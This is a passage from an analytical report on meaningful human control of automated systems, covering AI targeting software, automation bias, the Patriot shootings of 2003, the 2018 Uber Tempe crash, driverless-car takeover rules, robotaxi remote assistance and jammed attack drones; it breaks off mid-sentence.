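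The second premise is plausible only if the workload stays the same. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* describes the same hope, that people will leave technical details to the machine and spend more time on matters such as compliance with the law of war, but says this happens "in a perfect world". Suppose software cuts the time to prepare a target from an hour to ten minutes. An officer could spend the other fifty minutes studying the neighbourhood, or could prepare five more targets. In its new targeting doctrine, the Pentagon expects AI to "increase the tempo of operations", which suggests that much of the saved time will go into more targets. A commander who wants the benefit the delegation described would have to protect the saved time, perhaps by limiting the number of cases per officer.

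The delegation's best example for the third premise is an Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. This example is convincing because practically no pilot wants to hit the ground, and instruments can measure the distance to it. It is much harder to measure whether a man with a rifle is a fighter, a guard or a farmer. The delegation's other examples are closer to combat. A weapon could stay within the bounds of an enemy headquarters, or home in on radio signals that civilian objects generally do not emit. In both cases, a person has judged a whole class of targets beforehand, and the machine applies that judgment.

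Approving a target in advance works as long as the facts behind the judgment hold. The delegation itself notes that an attack on an authorised target could become unintended if the two sides agreed a ceasefire after the authorisation. An officer who had to approve the strike just before it happened would have a chance to hear about the ceasefire. Late approval is therefore more valuable the longer the time between the original decision and the attack.

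Trabucco objects that requiring an operator's positive action "negates the added advantage of autonomous capabilities", because human thinking is slower and can be mistaken. This objection is strong when a missile is seconds from a ship, but much weaker when analysts have watched a building for a month and another ten minutes would make no difference.

The fourth premise is the hardest to settle. Carrying out a commander's intentions is not enough if they are reckless, though the delegation partly addresses this by tying them to the law of war. The harder disagreement is the familiar one over whether people should control the operation or each attack. Anyone who thinks each attack needs its own human decision will reject the premise, however reliable the weapon is.

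The argument shows that a person can approve an action without exercising judgment, and that approval is sometimes unnecessary. It does not show that approval generally adds little, because that depends on how people respond to a machine's recommendations.

### Do people defer to machines?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A person may accept a wrong recommendation or miss a problem because the machine did not flag it. Linda Skitka and colleagues demonstrated both errors in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They gave volunteers a simulated flight task, and some also had a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Volunteers with the aid missed events that it did not flag, and they followed its wrong advice even when fully reliable instruments contradicted it. Volunteers without the aid did better at the monitoring task.

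The likely reason is that checking takes effort and seldom finds an error when the machine is good. UNECE gives the same reason for monitoring drivers, who are more likely to trust a better system and supervise it less closely. Improving the machine may therefore make the human check worse, which is a problem for any rule that relies on approval.

People can also distrust automated outputs prematurely, an inclination that researchers from Georgetown, the University of Pennsylvania and West Point call "algorithm aversion" in a paper covered by Defense One (2026). They say this can also cause accidents and mistakes.

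The most relevant experiments so far are the two in *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*. They tested how 2,015 Israeli military personnel responded to a close replica of an AI targeting system that a military uses. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the AI system, especially where a strike would cause high collateral damage. According to a Carnegie Endowment (2026) article, apparently by the same researchers, participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the software, but more detailed information removed the difference. The researchers found no automation bias in this setting, but warned that it was a single study with clear limitations.

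This is good evidence that soldiers do not automatically trust a computer more than a colleague, at least when they can see that civilians may die. It is weaker evidence that their review works, because a person can distrust a machine without being able to tell its good recommendations from its bad ones. If explanations help reviewers recognise sound recommendations, more approvals are an improvement, but a persuasive explanation of a bad recommendation would also lead to more approvals. An experiment also cannot fully reproduce months of routine use, during which reviewers may gradually come to trust a usually reliable system too much.

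How a recommendation is presented may also matter. Trabucco suggests that an operator might respond differently to a 95% probability that a target is an enemy than to a 5% probability that it is not, although the two are equivalent. A rule that requires approval but does not cover the display therefore leaves much of the decision to the display's designer. Training can also help. The American delegation drew this lesson from studies of the Patriot system's attacks on friendly aircraft, which indicated that better training and closer adherence to procedures could prevent such mistakes.

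### When software recommends the target

Target-recommendation systems analyse intelligence and suggest whom or what to attack. A person makes the final decision, so these systems look like a clear case of in-the-loop control. American policy on autonomous weapons largely does not apply to them. Rosen and Anderson-Samways point out in *AI Decision Support Systems* that Directive 3000.09 covers autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but not software that recommends targets or ranks courses of action for commanders. They think this software has received little scrutiny because people wrongly presume that it leaves the human role intact. Under the directive, a missile that selects its own target may therefore need approval from senior officials, while software that proposes a thousand targets for ordinary missiles does not.

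The best-known account of such a system in use concerns Gaza. In April 2024, the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham reported in *+972 Magazine* that the Israeli army had used a system called Lavender to mark suspected militants as targets. He cited six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. One described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to check that the person was male. According to Abraham, the army knew that the system was wrong in about 10% of cases.

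The army denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The figure of 20 seconds per review is one officer's recollection, not a measured average. The army's reply is mostly about its rules, so it does not show how long the reviews took.

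A reviewer who spends 20 seconds on each case handles 180 an hour. If 10% of the recommendations are wrong, 18 of those cases are mistakes, and a reviewer who catches half of them approves nine wrong targets an hour. The 50% catch rate is an assumption, and probably too high for a reviewer who checks only whether the target is male, since that check does not distinguish civilian men from combatants.

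Slower review makes each approval more trustworthy only if the reviewer uses the extra time to catch more mistakes. Suppose the reviewer spends five minutes on each case and still catches half the mistakes. Of the 12 cases reviewed each hour, on average 1.2 are wrong and 0.6 are wrongly approved. Fewer mistakes pass each hour than with faster review, but about 5% of the approved targets are wrong at either speed. The original 180 cases would also take 15 hours to review.

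Distrust alone does not help much either. A reviewer who dislikes the software and rejects half of its recommendations at random would also stop nine mistakes an hour, but would reject 81 correct recommendations too, and 10% of the approved targets would still be wrong. A low approval rate therefore does not show that a reviewer is judging carefully. An army could test its reviewers' judgment by mixing known errors into the cases and counting how many they catch, much as airports test baggage screeners with fake weapons.

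In its April 2026 targeting doctrine, the Pentagon foresees a move to human monitoring, which would give human approval a smaller role. According to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV, the Pentagon also expects AI to shorten the time between detecting a target and attacking it.

The doctrine also warns against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", and an appendix adds that automation does not replace human thinking. The doctrine calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. Commanders remain responsible for complying with the law of war whatever tools they use, so blame may simply fall on the nearest human.

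Some uses of AI could strengthen human review. The doctrine suggests using software to corroborate a target by comparing data from several sources. Targeting experts told Bloomberg that an automated check against public sites such as Google Maps might flag anomalies for a person to examine. Unlike a recommendation to proceed, such a flag gives the reviewer a reason to stop.

The Pentagon maintains that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, and added that its AI does not autonomously select or strike targets. This reply is compatible with the doctrine, because it describes present practice, while the doctrine's passage on AI-initiated action is about the future. It is also compatible with very hasty approvals, because an officer who accepts a recommended target in 20 seconds has formally selected it. The Pentagon did not explain in its reply which decisions count as critical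 or how much time and information an officer must have to make them.

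## The power to override

A person on the loop can stop or correct the machine, but the machine acts if the person does nothing. The Patriot air-defence system can work with a human in the loop or on it. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) explains that in semi-automatic mode the system fires only if an operator authorises the shot, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator halts it. Hawley, an Army Research Laboratory psychologist, has more than 35 years of experience with the Patriot and similar systems.

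The advantage of automatic mode is speed. Hawley writes that shooting down a ballistic missile involves too many steps in too little time for a person to take part in each one. The drawback is that an operator who fails to override the system because they are distracted, confused or asleep has in effect agreed to the shot.

### When an override is real

A stop button gives a person control only if the person can use it before the harm occurs. One can write this condition as an inequality:

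time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act + time for the machine to respond < time until the harm

The time on the right starts at the first sign of trouble the person could perceive, which may come well after the fault.

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and its driver needs three seconds to take over. The car covers 90 metres before the driver does anything. If it then brakes at 8 m/s², it needs another 56 metres to stop, so the driver needs at least 146 metres' notice of an obstacle. A driver who gets 120 metres' notice and takes over in the expected three seconds has only 30 metres left for braking and hits the obstacle at about 20 m/s.

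If a ship's radar detects an incoming missile 12 km away flying at 600 m/s, the missile will arrive in 20 seconds. Suppose the ship must intercept it at least 3 km away, the interceptor takes five seconds to get there, and the radar takes four seconds to confirm what it is tracking. The ship must then launch within ten seconds of detection, which leaves the crew six seconds to approve the launch if they are in the loop, or to forbid it if they are on the loop. If the crew can also abort the interceptor in flight, as Patriot crews can, they gain up to five more seconds to correct a mistaken launch without slowing the defence.

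Understanding can take longer than any other step, and it depends heavily on the display. *Machine Failing* (2024), a study of military accidents that involved software, describes how the American warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The crew decided to fire about four minutes after the aircraft appeared on radar. The ship's Aegis combat system correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker would. An engineer on the project had argued for an indicator of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Without one, the crew had to calculate this during combat from altitudes taken at different times. The crew was in the loop, since it chose to fire, but an operator deciding whether to stop a machine needs the same understanding.

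### Weapon A and Weapon B

Firlej and Taeihagh contrast Weapon A, which nobody can override once a person has framed its task, with Weapon B, whose operator has very little time to veto its choice of target. They leave open whether a human controls Weapon B.

Whether an override gives the operator control depends on how long the operator needs to judge the particular attack. Suppose Weapon B allows three seconds for a veto, but the operator needs eight to tell a military lorry from a civilian one. The operator then has no more control over that attack than with Weapon A, even though Weapon B's specification lists an override. If the same operator needs only two seconds to recognise the red cross on a hospital roof, they can veto an attack on the hospital in time. An operator can therefore have control over some of a weapon's mistakes and not others.

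An operator could also meet the deadline by vetoing every attack, or none, without trying to understand them. Vetoing every attack makes Weapon B useless, and vetoing none makes it equivalent to Weapon A. Either way, the operator has made the decision before the operation starts, so the veto doesn't give them direct control in any useful sense.

Weapon B still has an advantage over Weapon A if it makes a series of attacks. An operator who is too slow to prevent the first attack might stop the weapon before the fifth. A short veto window can thus leave a person in control of the operation but not of each attack, which is less than campaigners for meaningful human control asked for.

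Firlej and Taeihagh also note that the 2012 directive gave operators no specific guidance on when to override. In their example, Weapon B has gone beyond its initial selection of targets while fighting an enemy autonomous weapon that will stop only when it has destroyed its opponent. A veto might leave the operator's side exposed, but without one the unauthorised attack would continue. Weighing this during the fight uses up part of the veto window, so clear rules written beforehand would make the override faster and more consistent.

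### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three people. The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March 2003. According to the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's flight path as it began its descent matched the Patriot computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The crew's display showed such a missile coming straight at them, and they fired in self-defence, within their rules of engagement.

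The crew had about one minute to decide, far longer than the crew of the ship in the earlier example. But nearly every check available to them supported the mistake:

- The computer's criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, so they were very broad.
- The Tornado did not answer the electronic query that distinguishes friends from enemies, probably because its equipment had lost power without warning the aircrew.
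- The Patriot unit had not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted version of the query.
- Its communications equipment was still in transit from the United States, so the crew could not see the wider air picture.

The crew had time to use the override, but almost no information that would have led them to do so. Waiting would probably have helped, because the computer would have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But the Army had trained them to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system," in the words of the Ministry of Defence.

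According to Hawley, commanders then had units put their launchers on standby to allow a second look at each target. The system could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. About ten days later, a Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist. *Machine Failing* explains that when several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create false missile tracks. The officer in charge at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted to prepare, but the units below him were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired, destroying an American F/A-18 and killing the pilot.

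The standby rule had made an on-the-loop system work almost like an in-the-loop one, since nothing could fire without a human order. The rule failed because the order to prepare was also, in effect, the order to fire. The officer either did not know this or forgot it under pressure. A separate "fire" command would have prevented the accident.

An Army board recommended a formal reprimand for the officer because he did not abort the missile after launch. Hawley calls this hindsight and thinks the reprimand was unwarranted, since the crews in both shootings did what the Army had trained them to do. Firlej and Taeihagh write of an operator's "right (or duty)" to override, and the board treated it as a duty. Holding an operator to that duty is fair only if the operator has a realistic chance of recognising the error in time.

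In a third incident, on 25 March, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the battery with a missile, without casualties. The Patriot did not launch a missile, which probably explains why Hawley counts two shootings of friendly aircraft in 11 engagements, while *Machine Failing* counts three incidents in 12.

The Defense Science Board (2005) found that the Patriot's "largely automatic" protocol, which suited heavy missile attacks, was a poor match for this war. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, while Patriots engaged only nine enemy ballistic missiles. Patriots mistakenly shot at friendly aircraft twice, which is only about once per 20,000 sorties. But because there were so few enemy missiles, those aircraft were two of the 11 targets that Patriots shot at. At the same error rate, friendly aircraft would be a much smaller share of the targets in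 a war with thousands of incoming missiles.

The board recommended more operator oversight and control, which would require new software, displays and training. It also judged that the Patriots had successfully engaged eight of the nine missiles and probably the ninth, so automation worked well against the missiles it was meant to stop. Requiring human approval to fire on aircraft, while letting the system fire automatically on missiles, would not have saved either crew, because the software had classified both aircraft as missiles. Hawley's more promising criticism is that automatic mode gave operators few points at which they could influence an engagement without taking it over completely.

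*Machine Failing* traces much of the problem to the way the Army bought the system. The contractor, Raytheon, left most feedback and evaluation until development was nearly complete, when it was too late to change the basic design. Operators then had to make up for weaknesses the developers had left in place, including unreliable identification of friendly aircraft, a problem that had already shown up in training exercises.

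### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An employee sat behind the wheel to supervise the software and take over if necessary. The main account of the crash is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents.

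| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph (71 km/h) | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Switches between "other", "vehicle" and "bicycle" and predicts no collision | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it | Still looking down |
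| 1.2 | Recognises the danger and begins to suppress braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| 1 | Continues to suppress braking | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph (63 km/h) | Begins to steer left |

The software discarded the pedestrian's earlier positions every time it reclassified her, so it could not work out that she was moving across the road. It could also account for people crossing away from a crosswalk only by tracking someone it had consistently classified as a pedestrian.

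Uber's engineers added the one-second suppression because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. They meant the second to give the software time to check the hazard or the operator time to take over. But the software did not alert the operator when the second began, and the car covered about 19 metres during it. If the car then could not avoid the crash within its braking limits, the software did not brake hard to reduce the impact. The alert came 0.2 seconds before the collision, too late for anyone to respond.

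The override therefore depended entirely on the operator watching the road. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to detect the pedestrian and respond in time to prevent the crash. The operator was streaming a video on her phone and had looked down towards it for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. The agency named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor safety management and Arizona's insufficient oversight among the contributing factors.

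Uber had removed other protections that did not depend on her, which left her as the main safeguard in a kind of emergency that a machine could have handled better. It used two operators per car until about five months before the crash. It also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted emergency braking while its own system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 and cut the speed to below 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so these results are probably somewhat optimistic, but a British test on a closed course also found that the car either avoided a dummy or slowed substantially.

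### How long drivers need

One second is also far less than most drivers need when a car asks them to take over. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton reviewed earlier experiments and found an average response time of about three seconds. They then tested 26 drivers in a simulator at 70 mph. The car asked them to resume control when there was no emergency, sometimes while they were reading and sometimes while they had no other task.

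| Driver's activity | Median response | Slowest response |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 4.6 seconds | About 26 seconds |
| Reading | About 6.1 seconds | About 21 seconds |

At 30 m/s, a car travels about 180 metres in the median time for a reading driver and 780 metres in the slowest time recorded. The drivers had no reason to hurry, so these times overstate how long people would take in an emergency. But they measure only how long drivers took to resume control, and a driver may need longer to understand the traffic well enough to drive safely. With only 26 people, the results give little indication of how common the longest delays are, but they show that an average is a poor basis for a safety rule, since half the drivers will be late if a car allows exactly the median time.

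UN Regulation 157, which came into force in 2021, allows for drivers who are slow to take over by requiring the car to keep driving in the meantime. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways and similar roads. When the system nears its limits, it issues a "transition demand", a warning to take over that escalates if the driver does not react. The car must generally wait at least ten seconds before it begins a "minimum risk manoeuvre", in which it slows down and stops with its hazard lights on, but it can begin earlier after a severe failure. The system must also check throughout the journey that the driver is in the seat, belted and available to respond.

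Ten seconds would have been enough for most of the drivers in the simulator to take control, but not for the slowest. If a driver does not take over in time, the car stops by itself. This is much safer than driving on with nobody in control, but it may leave the car stationary on a motorway.

The transition demand cannot deal with sudden obstacles. A car at 130 km/h, the regulation's upper speed limit since a later amendment, covers 361 metres in ten seconds. The long-range radar on Uber's test car could detect objects up to 180 metres away, a distance the car would cover in five seconds at that speed. A car can therefore realistically give ten seconds' notice of the end of a motorway, which is on the map, but not of a tyre lying in the road. The regulation requires the car to brake or swerve by itself when a collision is imminent, whereas Uber's design automated routine driving and relied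 on the person in an emergency.

### Loss of vigilance and skill

The general in charge of Army air defence described the Patriot operators' problem to Hawley's laboratory as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." According to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by Widgets Alone*, he worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation". Automation bias also affects people who must approve each action, but supervisors have the additional problem that they may have nothing to do for hours.

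People get worse at noticing a machine's failures as the failures become rarer. The NTSB cites research on this from air traffic control, aviation and industrial monitoring. The Tempe crash fits the pattern, though the operator's phone use makes it an extreme case. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times. The operator had completed it 73 times with the software driving, so her experience suggested that nothing would go wrong. None of the 37 crashes and incidents Uber had recorded since September 2016 involved hitting a pedestrian.

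Training alone is unlikely to solve this. The operator had completed a three-week course and received a reward for her performance a few months earlier. Her supervisors could have seen her behaviour on the car's inward-facing camera but rarely reviewed the videos. After the crash, Uber installed cameras that chime and notify a supervisor when the person in the driver's seat looks away for several seconds. It also limited time in that seat to four hours per shift, with a break after two. Planning for inattention as a predictable hazard of the job is more realistic than relying on a rule against phones.

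Firlej and Taeihagh note that people can also lose the skills they hand over to a machine. A driver who lets the car steer on every motorway gets less practice, but must still take over in the situations the software handles worst. The British inquiry found a related problem among the Patriot crews, whose training focused on recognising generic threats, not on identifying false alarms, even though spotting false alarms was the main thing a human could add. A camera can make drivers watch the road, but they still need practice to handle events such as a skid.

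In *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), Bode and Watts argue that decades of automation have moved air-defence operators from active control to passive supervision. They catalogued 28 air-defence systems and studied failures involving four of them. They believe operators need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question the machine's choices. They want international law to require all three, along with the ability to abort an attack.

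Bode and Watts chose cases in which something went badly wrong, so their study cannot show how often operators stop a mistake. But their conditions are sensible, and the Tornado's destruction illustrates what happens when those conditions are not met. Bode and Watts are less convincing when they call human-machine interaction, rather than earlier stages such as development, the decisive element of control. On the Vincennes, leaving out the indicator was a development decision, and it limited how much the crew could understand.

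### The Level 2 driver

Traffic law generally calls the person at the wheel of a Level 2 car the driver, but in the typology this person is on the loop for steering and speed, because the car keeps driving if the person does nothing. Uber's operator had much the same task, although the company was developing a system that would eventually need no operator.

The Level 2 driver is in some ways worse off than the Level 3 driver. A Level 3 system must recognise when it is reaching its limits and give the driver time to respond. A Level 2 car may steer towards a barrier without warning because its software has not recognised the problem, so the driver must notice it. The NTSB found that inattention and overreliance on automation contributed to Level 2 crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in 2018.

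The law should keep calling this person a driver, because otherwise nobody would have a clear duty to watch a car that cannot detect all its own failures. But the label doesn't make that duty easy to perform, so rules for Level 2 also need to cover what the manufacturer does to keep the person attentive. After Williston, the NTSB asked six manufacturers to improve how their cars detect and respond to a driver's loss of engagement, and most answered with plans to do so.

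### Must anyone be in the car?

By 2018, according to Firlej and Taeihagh, American states had taken four approaches to requiring a human driver in an automated vehicle.

| Approach | Examples |
|---|---|
| The law does not say whether a driver is necessary | New Jersey, New Hampshire, Montana |
| A licensed driver must sit in the driver's seat, ready to take over, and the car must have a manual override | Illinois, Connecticut, Washington, D.C. |
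| The car may be empty, but a remote operator must be able to take over | California |
| The car needs no human driver on board | Florida, Michigan, Tennessee, Arizona, Georgia |

The Tempe car would have met the main requirements of the second approach, which looks like the strictest form of human control. The operator had a valid licence and sat in the driver's seat, and she could take over at any moment by braking, steering, accelerating or pressing a knob. A legislature can require a person and a means of taking over much more easily than it can require the person to pay attention. Firlej and Taeihagh note that none of the states in this group specified which driving tasks the person had to perform or under what conditions.

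Arizona's rules show that having a person on board can weaken oversight. An order of 1 March 2018 required companies that tested empty cars to state in writing that the cars met federal standards and could reach a safe stop by themselves. Companies that kept a person on board were exempt, so Uber submitted no statement. The state had no process for checking the statements it received. The crash happened less than three weeks after the order. A state that relaxes its other requirements because someone is behind the wheel should at least check that this person can do the job.

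States that do not require a person in the car to oversee it have since become the main market for driverless taxis. By mid-2025, Waymo was carrying paying passengers with nobody in the driver's seat in Arizona, California, Georgia and Texas. Texas has allowed driverless cars since 2017 and still does not require such a person, but a 2025 law requires companies to get state authorisation before operating driverless cars commercially.

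In June 2026, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which sets federal vehicle safety standards, proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles without manual controls. It expects that passengers will still be able to order these vehicles to stop.

A stop command gives a passenger much less control than a pedal. A pedal slows the car immediately and in proportion to the pressure, but with a stop command, the software controls where and how quickly the car stops. A stop command would hardly help in an emergency like the Tempe crash, since a passenger in the back seat has no reason to watch the road and may not know how to drive. It is more useful when harm develops slowly, for example if a passenger falls ill or smells smoke.

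Even then, the vehicle's response could take up most of the available time. Spending 40 seconds looking for a safe place to pull over is sensible if the passenger feels sick, but not if the car is driving into floodwater. If passengers are expected to be able to order a stop, there needs to be a limit on how long the vehicle may take to respond, and probably a faster option for emergencies.

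## Remote control and remote assistance

Passengers in a driverless taxi can at most order it to stop, so anyone with more control must be outside the car. The term "remote control" covers three roles with very different powers. A remote driver or pilot steers the machine. A remote supervisor watches a machine that steers itself and can override it. A remote assistant responds to a query from the machine, but the machine's software still selects the action.

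| Arrangement | If the person does nothing | Power over the next action | Place in the typology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driving or piloting | The machine falls back on a programmed response | Full, as long as the link works | In the loop |
| Remote supervision | The machine carries on | Can stop or change it, given enough time | On the loop |
| Remote assistance | The machine waits, or resolves the question by itself | Can permit or suggest, but not compel | In the loop if the machine waits for permission; otherwise design control |

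Remote assistance fits badly into the single row that Firlej and Taeihagh give to remote control, because an assistant cannot correct a car that has not sent a request for help.

Some of the best descriptions of remote assistance come from letters that Aurora (2026), a driverless truck company, and six other companies sent to Senator Edward Markey, who was investigating their remote staff. Motional, a robotaxi company, gives the example of a car that encounters unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point. The car stops and sends its plan to a remote agent, who can approve it or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and stays put if something is in the way, so both the agent and the software can block a plan.

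As long as the car waits for an answer, the agent is in the loop for the decision to proceed. But Waymo wrote to Markey that its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests before an agent replies. In those cases the agent doesn't control the decision, and what the car does depends on its design.

An assistant's answer can still determine what the car does. According to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, the NTSB found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from an assistant. All seven companies had assured Markey that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Software can check whether a suggested path is clear, but a car that requests help because it cannot interpret a scene has little basis for rejecting a wrong interpretation.

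Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, goes further. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis have remote drivers, and that what matters is whether the car and its assistants are acceptably safe together. But "driver" is the wrong word for someone who cannot brake or steer. Koopman is right to judge the car and its assistants together, because the school bus incident involved a human mistake that the software did not catch.

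### The link and the operator's picture

In remote driving, cameras record the scene, a computer compresses the video, and a mobile network carries it to a control room. The driver has to understand the picture and react before a command travels back to the vehicle. Latency, the delay in transmission, affects both directions, so the driver sees an outdated picture and the vehicle receives the command late.

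Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. A round trip to a foreign centre therefore takes about half a second. A car at 30 mph (48 km/h) covers nearly 7 metres in that time, and another 13 if the operator takes a second to react. Senator Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. At 10 mph, the top speed Tesla allows its remote operators, a car moves only about 1.3 metres in 300 milliseconds.

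A half-second delay matters much less to a stationary car waiting for advice, since the assistant needs longer than that to read the question. Markey's office still treats latency as a risk for remote assistance, although it concedes that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous level. Its worry about sudden emergencies seems misplaced if the cars avoid collisions by themselves, as the companies say they do. However, old information can mislead an assistant, for example if a school bus extends its stop sign just after the camera captures the image.

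The operator also sees only what the vehicle sends. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car's sensors pick up, and can see its planned actions. Motional's agents get data from the exterior cameras and sensors but nothing from inside the cabin. If a lamp post hides a pedestrian from the cameras, the operator can't see the pedestrian either. A remote operator can therefore judge what the sensors show but, unlike a safety driver in the car, can't check the road independently.

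### What the companies have disclosed

The letters to Markey, from February and March 2026, give the fullest account so far of what remote staff may do.

| Company | Powers of remote staff | Location |
|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Information and advice | Texas, Pennsylvania |
| May Mobility | Suggest manoeuvres or approve those the car proposes | Michigan |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path; direct the car to move or stop in unusual cases | Nevada |
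| Nuro | Limited, structured input | United States |
| Tesla | Advice, changes of path, short low-speed moves; direct driving as a last resort | Texas, California |
| Waymo | Advice and suggested paths | Arizona, Michigan, the Philippines |
| Zoox | Guidance and suggested paths | United States |

Only Tesla describes using remote driving in service. After trying everything else, its operators can take over a car that is stationary or moving at no more than 2 mph and drive it at up to 10 mph. Tesla says this lets it move a badly placed car without waiting for someone to reach it. Waymo has a tool that prompts a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph, but says it has used the tool only in training.

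Waymo was also the only company to say how many agents it had on duty. *Advice not control* (2026) puts the number at about 70 worldwide for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or one agent for every 43 vehicles. About half the agents work in the Philippines and hold Philippine driving licences. A team in the United States handles collisions and other complex events. Waymo's letter adds that the certification firm TÜV SÜD audited the programme in 2025 and checked, among other things, that agents assisted the vehicles and did not drive them.

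None of the companies would say how often its cars request help. Markey's office takes this refusal as a reason to doubt their claims of autonomy. The rate would be ambiguous evidence, because a cautious car might request help in many situations it could handle alone. Waymo similarly calls the raw number of requests immaterial to its software's performance. But the number is essential for judging whether a company has enough staff. Motional disclosed only that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% now.

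### When the link fails

A car that loses contact with its control room can usually stop. *Order to Adopt*, the California Department of Motor Vehicles' 2026 rules, defines a minimal risk condition as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Waymo's cars can keep driving without a connection until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's cars also come to a controlled stop, and the company can send staff if nobody can resolve a problem remotely.

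An aircraft cannot pull over. A small drone can hover, but only until its battery runs out. Designers therefore have to choose among less comfortable options:

- Returning to base saves the drone, but it requires navigation that jamming may also have disrupted, and it can lead an enemy to the crew.
- Loitering gives the link time to recover but uses up fuel.
- Landing or crashing at once keeps the drone from straying but endangers people below and may hand it to the enemy.
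- Continuing the mission preserves the drone's military value but leaves nobody able to change its course or call off an attack.

The programmed response can also fail. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter drone lost its link during a test flight in Maryland. A software fault kept it from returning to base, and it entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. A year earlier, an Air Force crew lost control of a Reaper drone and it headed for the Afghan border, so the Air Force sent a fighter to shoot it down.

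### Drones that finish an attack alone

Jamming has made lost links routine in Ukraine. Pilots there fly many attack drones into their targets by watching live video from an onboard camera. The signal often fails in the last few hundred metres, when the drone drops behind trees or buildings or comes within range of a jammer near the target. Ukrainian developers have responded with terminal guidance. The pilot marks a vehicle on the screen, and the software follows its image and steers the drone towards it, even if the pilot loses the video. In a 2025 study for the think tank CSIS, Kateryna Bondar estimated that autonomous navigation raised the share of successful attacks from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her figures don't come from controlled trials, but they explain the demand for this software.

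If a pilot marks a lorry 500 metres away and the drone flies at 25 metres per second, it will strike 20 seconds later. The pilot is in the loop until the lorry is marked. After that, the pilot may be on the loop while the link holds, if the design allows an abort. Once jamming cuts the link, nobody can stop the attack, even if the crew climbs out with raised hands or the software switches to a similar lorry nearby. The weapon is then like a "fire and forget" missile after launch. Under the Pentagon's definitions it would probably still be semi-autonomous, because a person selected that particular lorry.

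People can also choose a weapon's targets before it loses contact with its operator. In June 2025 the Security Service of Ukraine attacked Russian air bases with 117 drones launched from lorries. According to the agency, operators flew the drones, but some lost their signal and used AI to continue along a planned route to designated targets. People had chosen those targets but could not reconsider if something changed after the signal failed. This is easier to defend for bombers parked on an air base than it would be for vehicles on a public road, where civilian traffic might arrive in the meantime.

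A third Ukrainian drone, the Saker Scout, may have gone further. Its manufacturer told *New Scientist* in 2023 that the drone could recognise 64 types of Russian military object and had carried out a small number of attacks without human oversight. If so, people chose the area and the types of target, but the software chose which vehicle to hit, so people had only indirect control over the individual attack. The claim is weak evidence of how armies use the drone because it comes from the company that sells it.

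The important difference is whether a person had selected the individual target before the link failed. The Pentagon's 2012 directive made this distinction for semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms, in a sentence the Pentagon later dropped. Jamming does not force an army to let a drone select its own target, since the drone can abandon the attack if no one has marked a target. Both sides in Ukraine also fly drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which radio jamming cannot interrupt. The pilot can keep control until impact, though the cable limits the drone's range and can snag or break.

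### How many operators a fleet needs

Remote assistance can also fail when every link works, if too many cars ask for help at once. The average number of busy operators is

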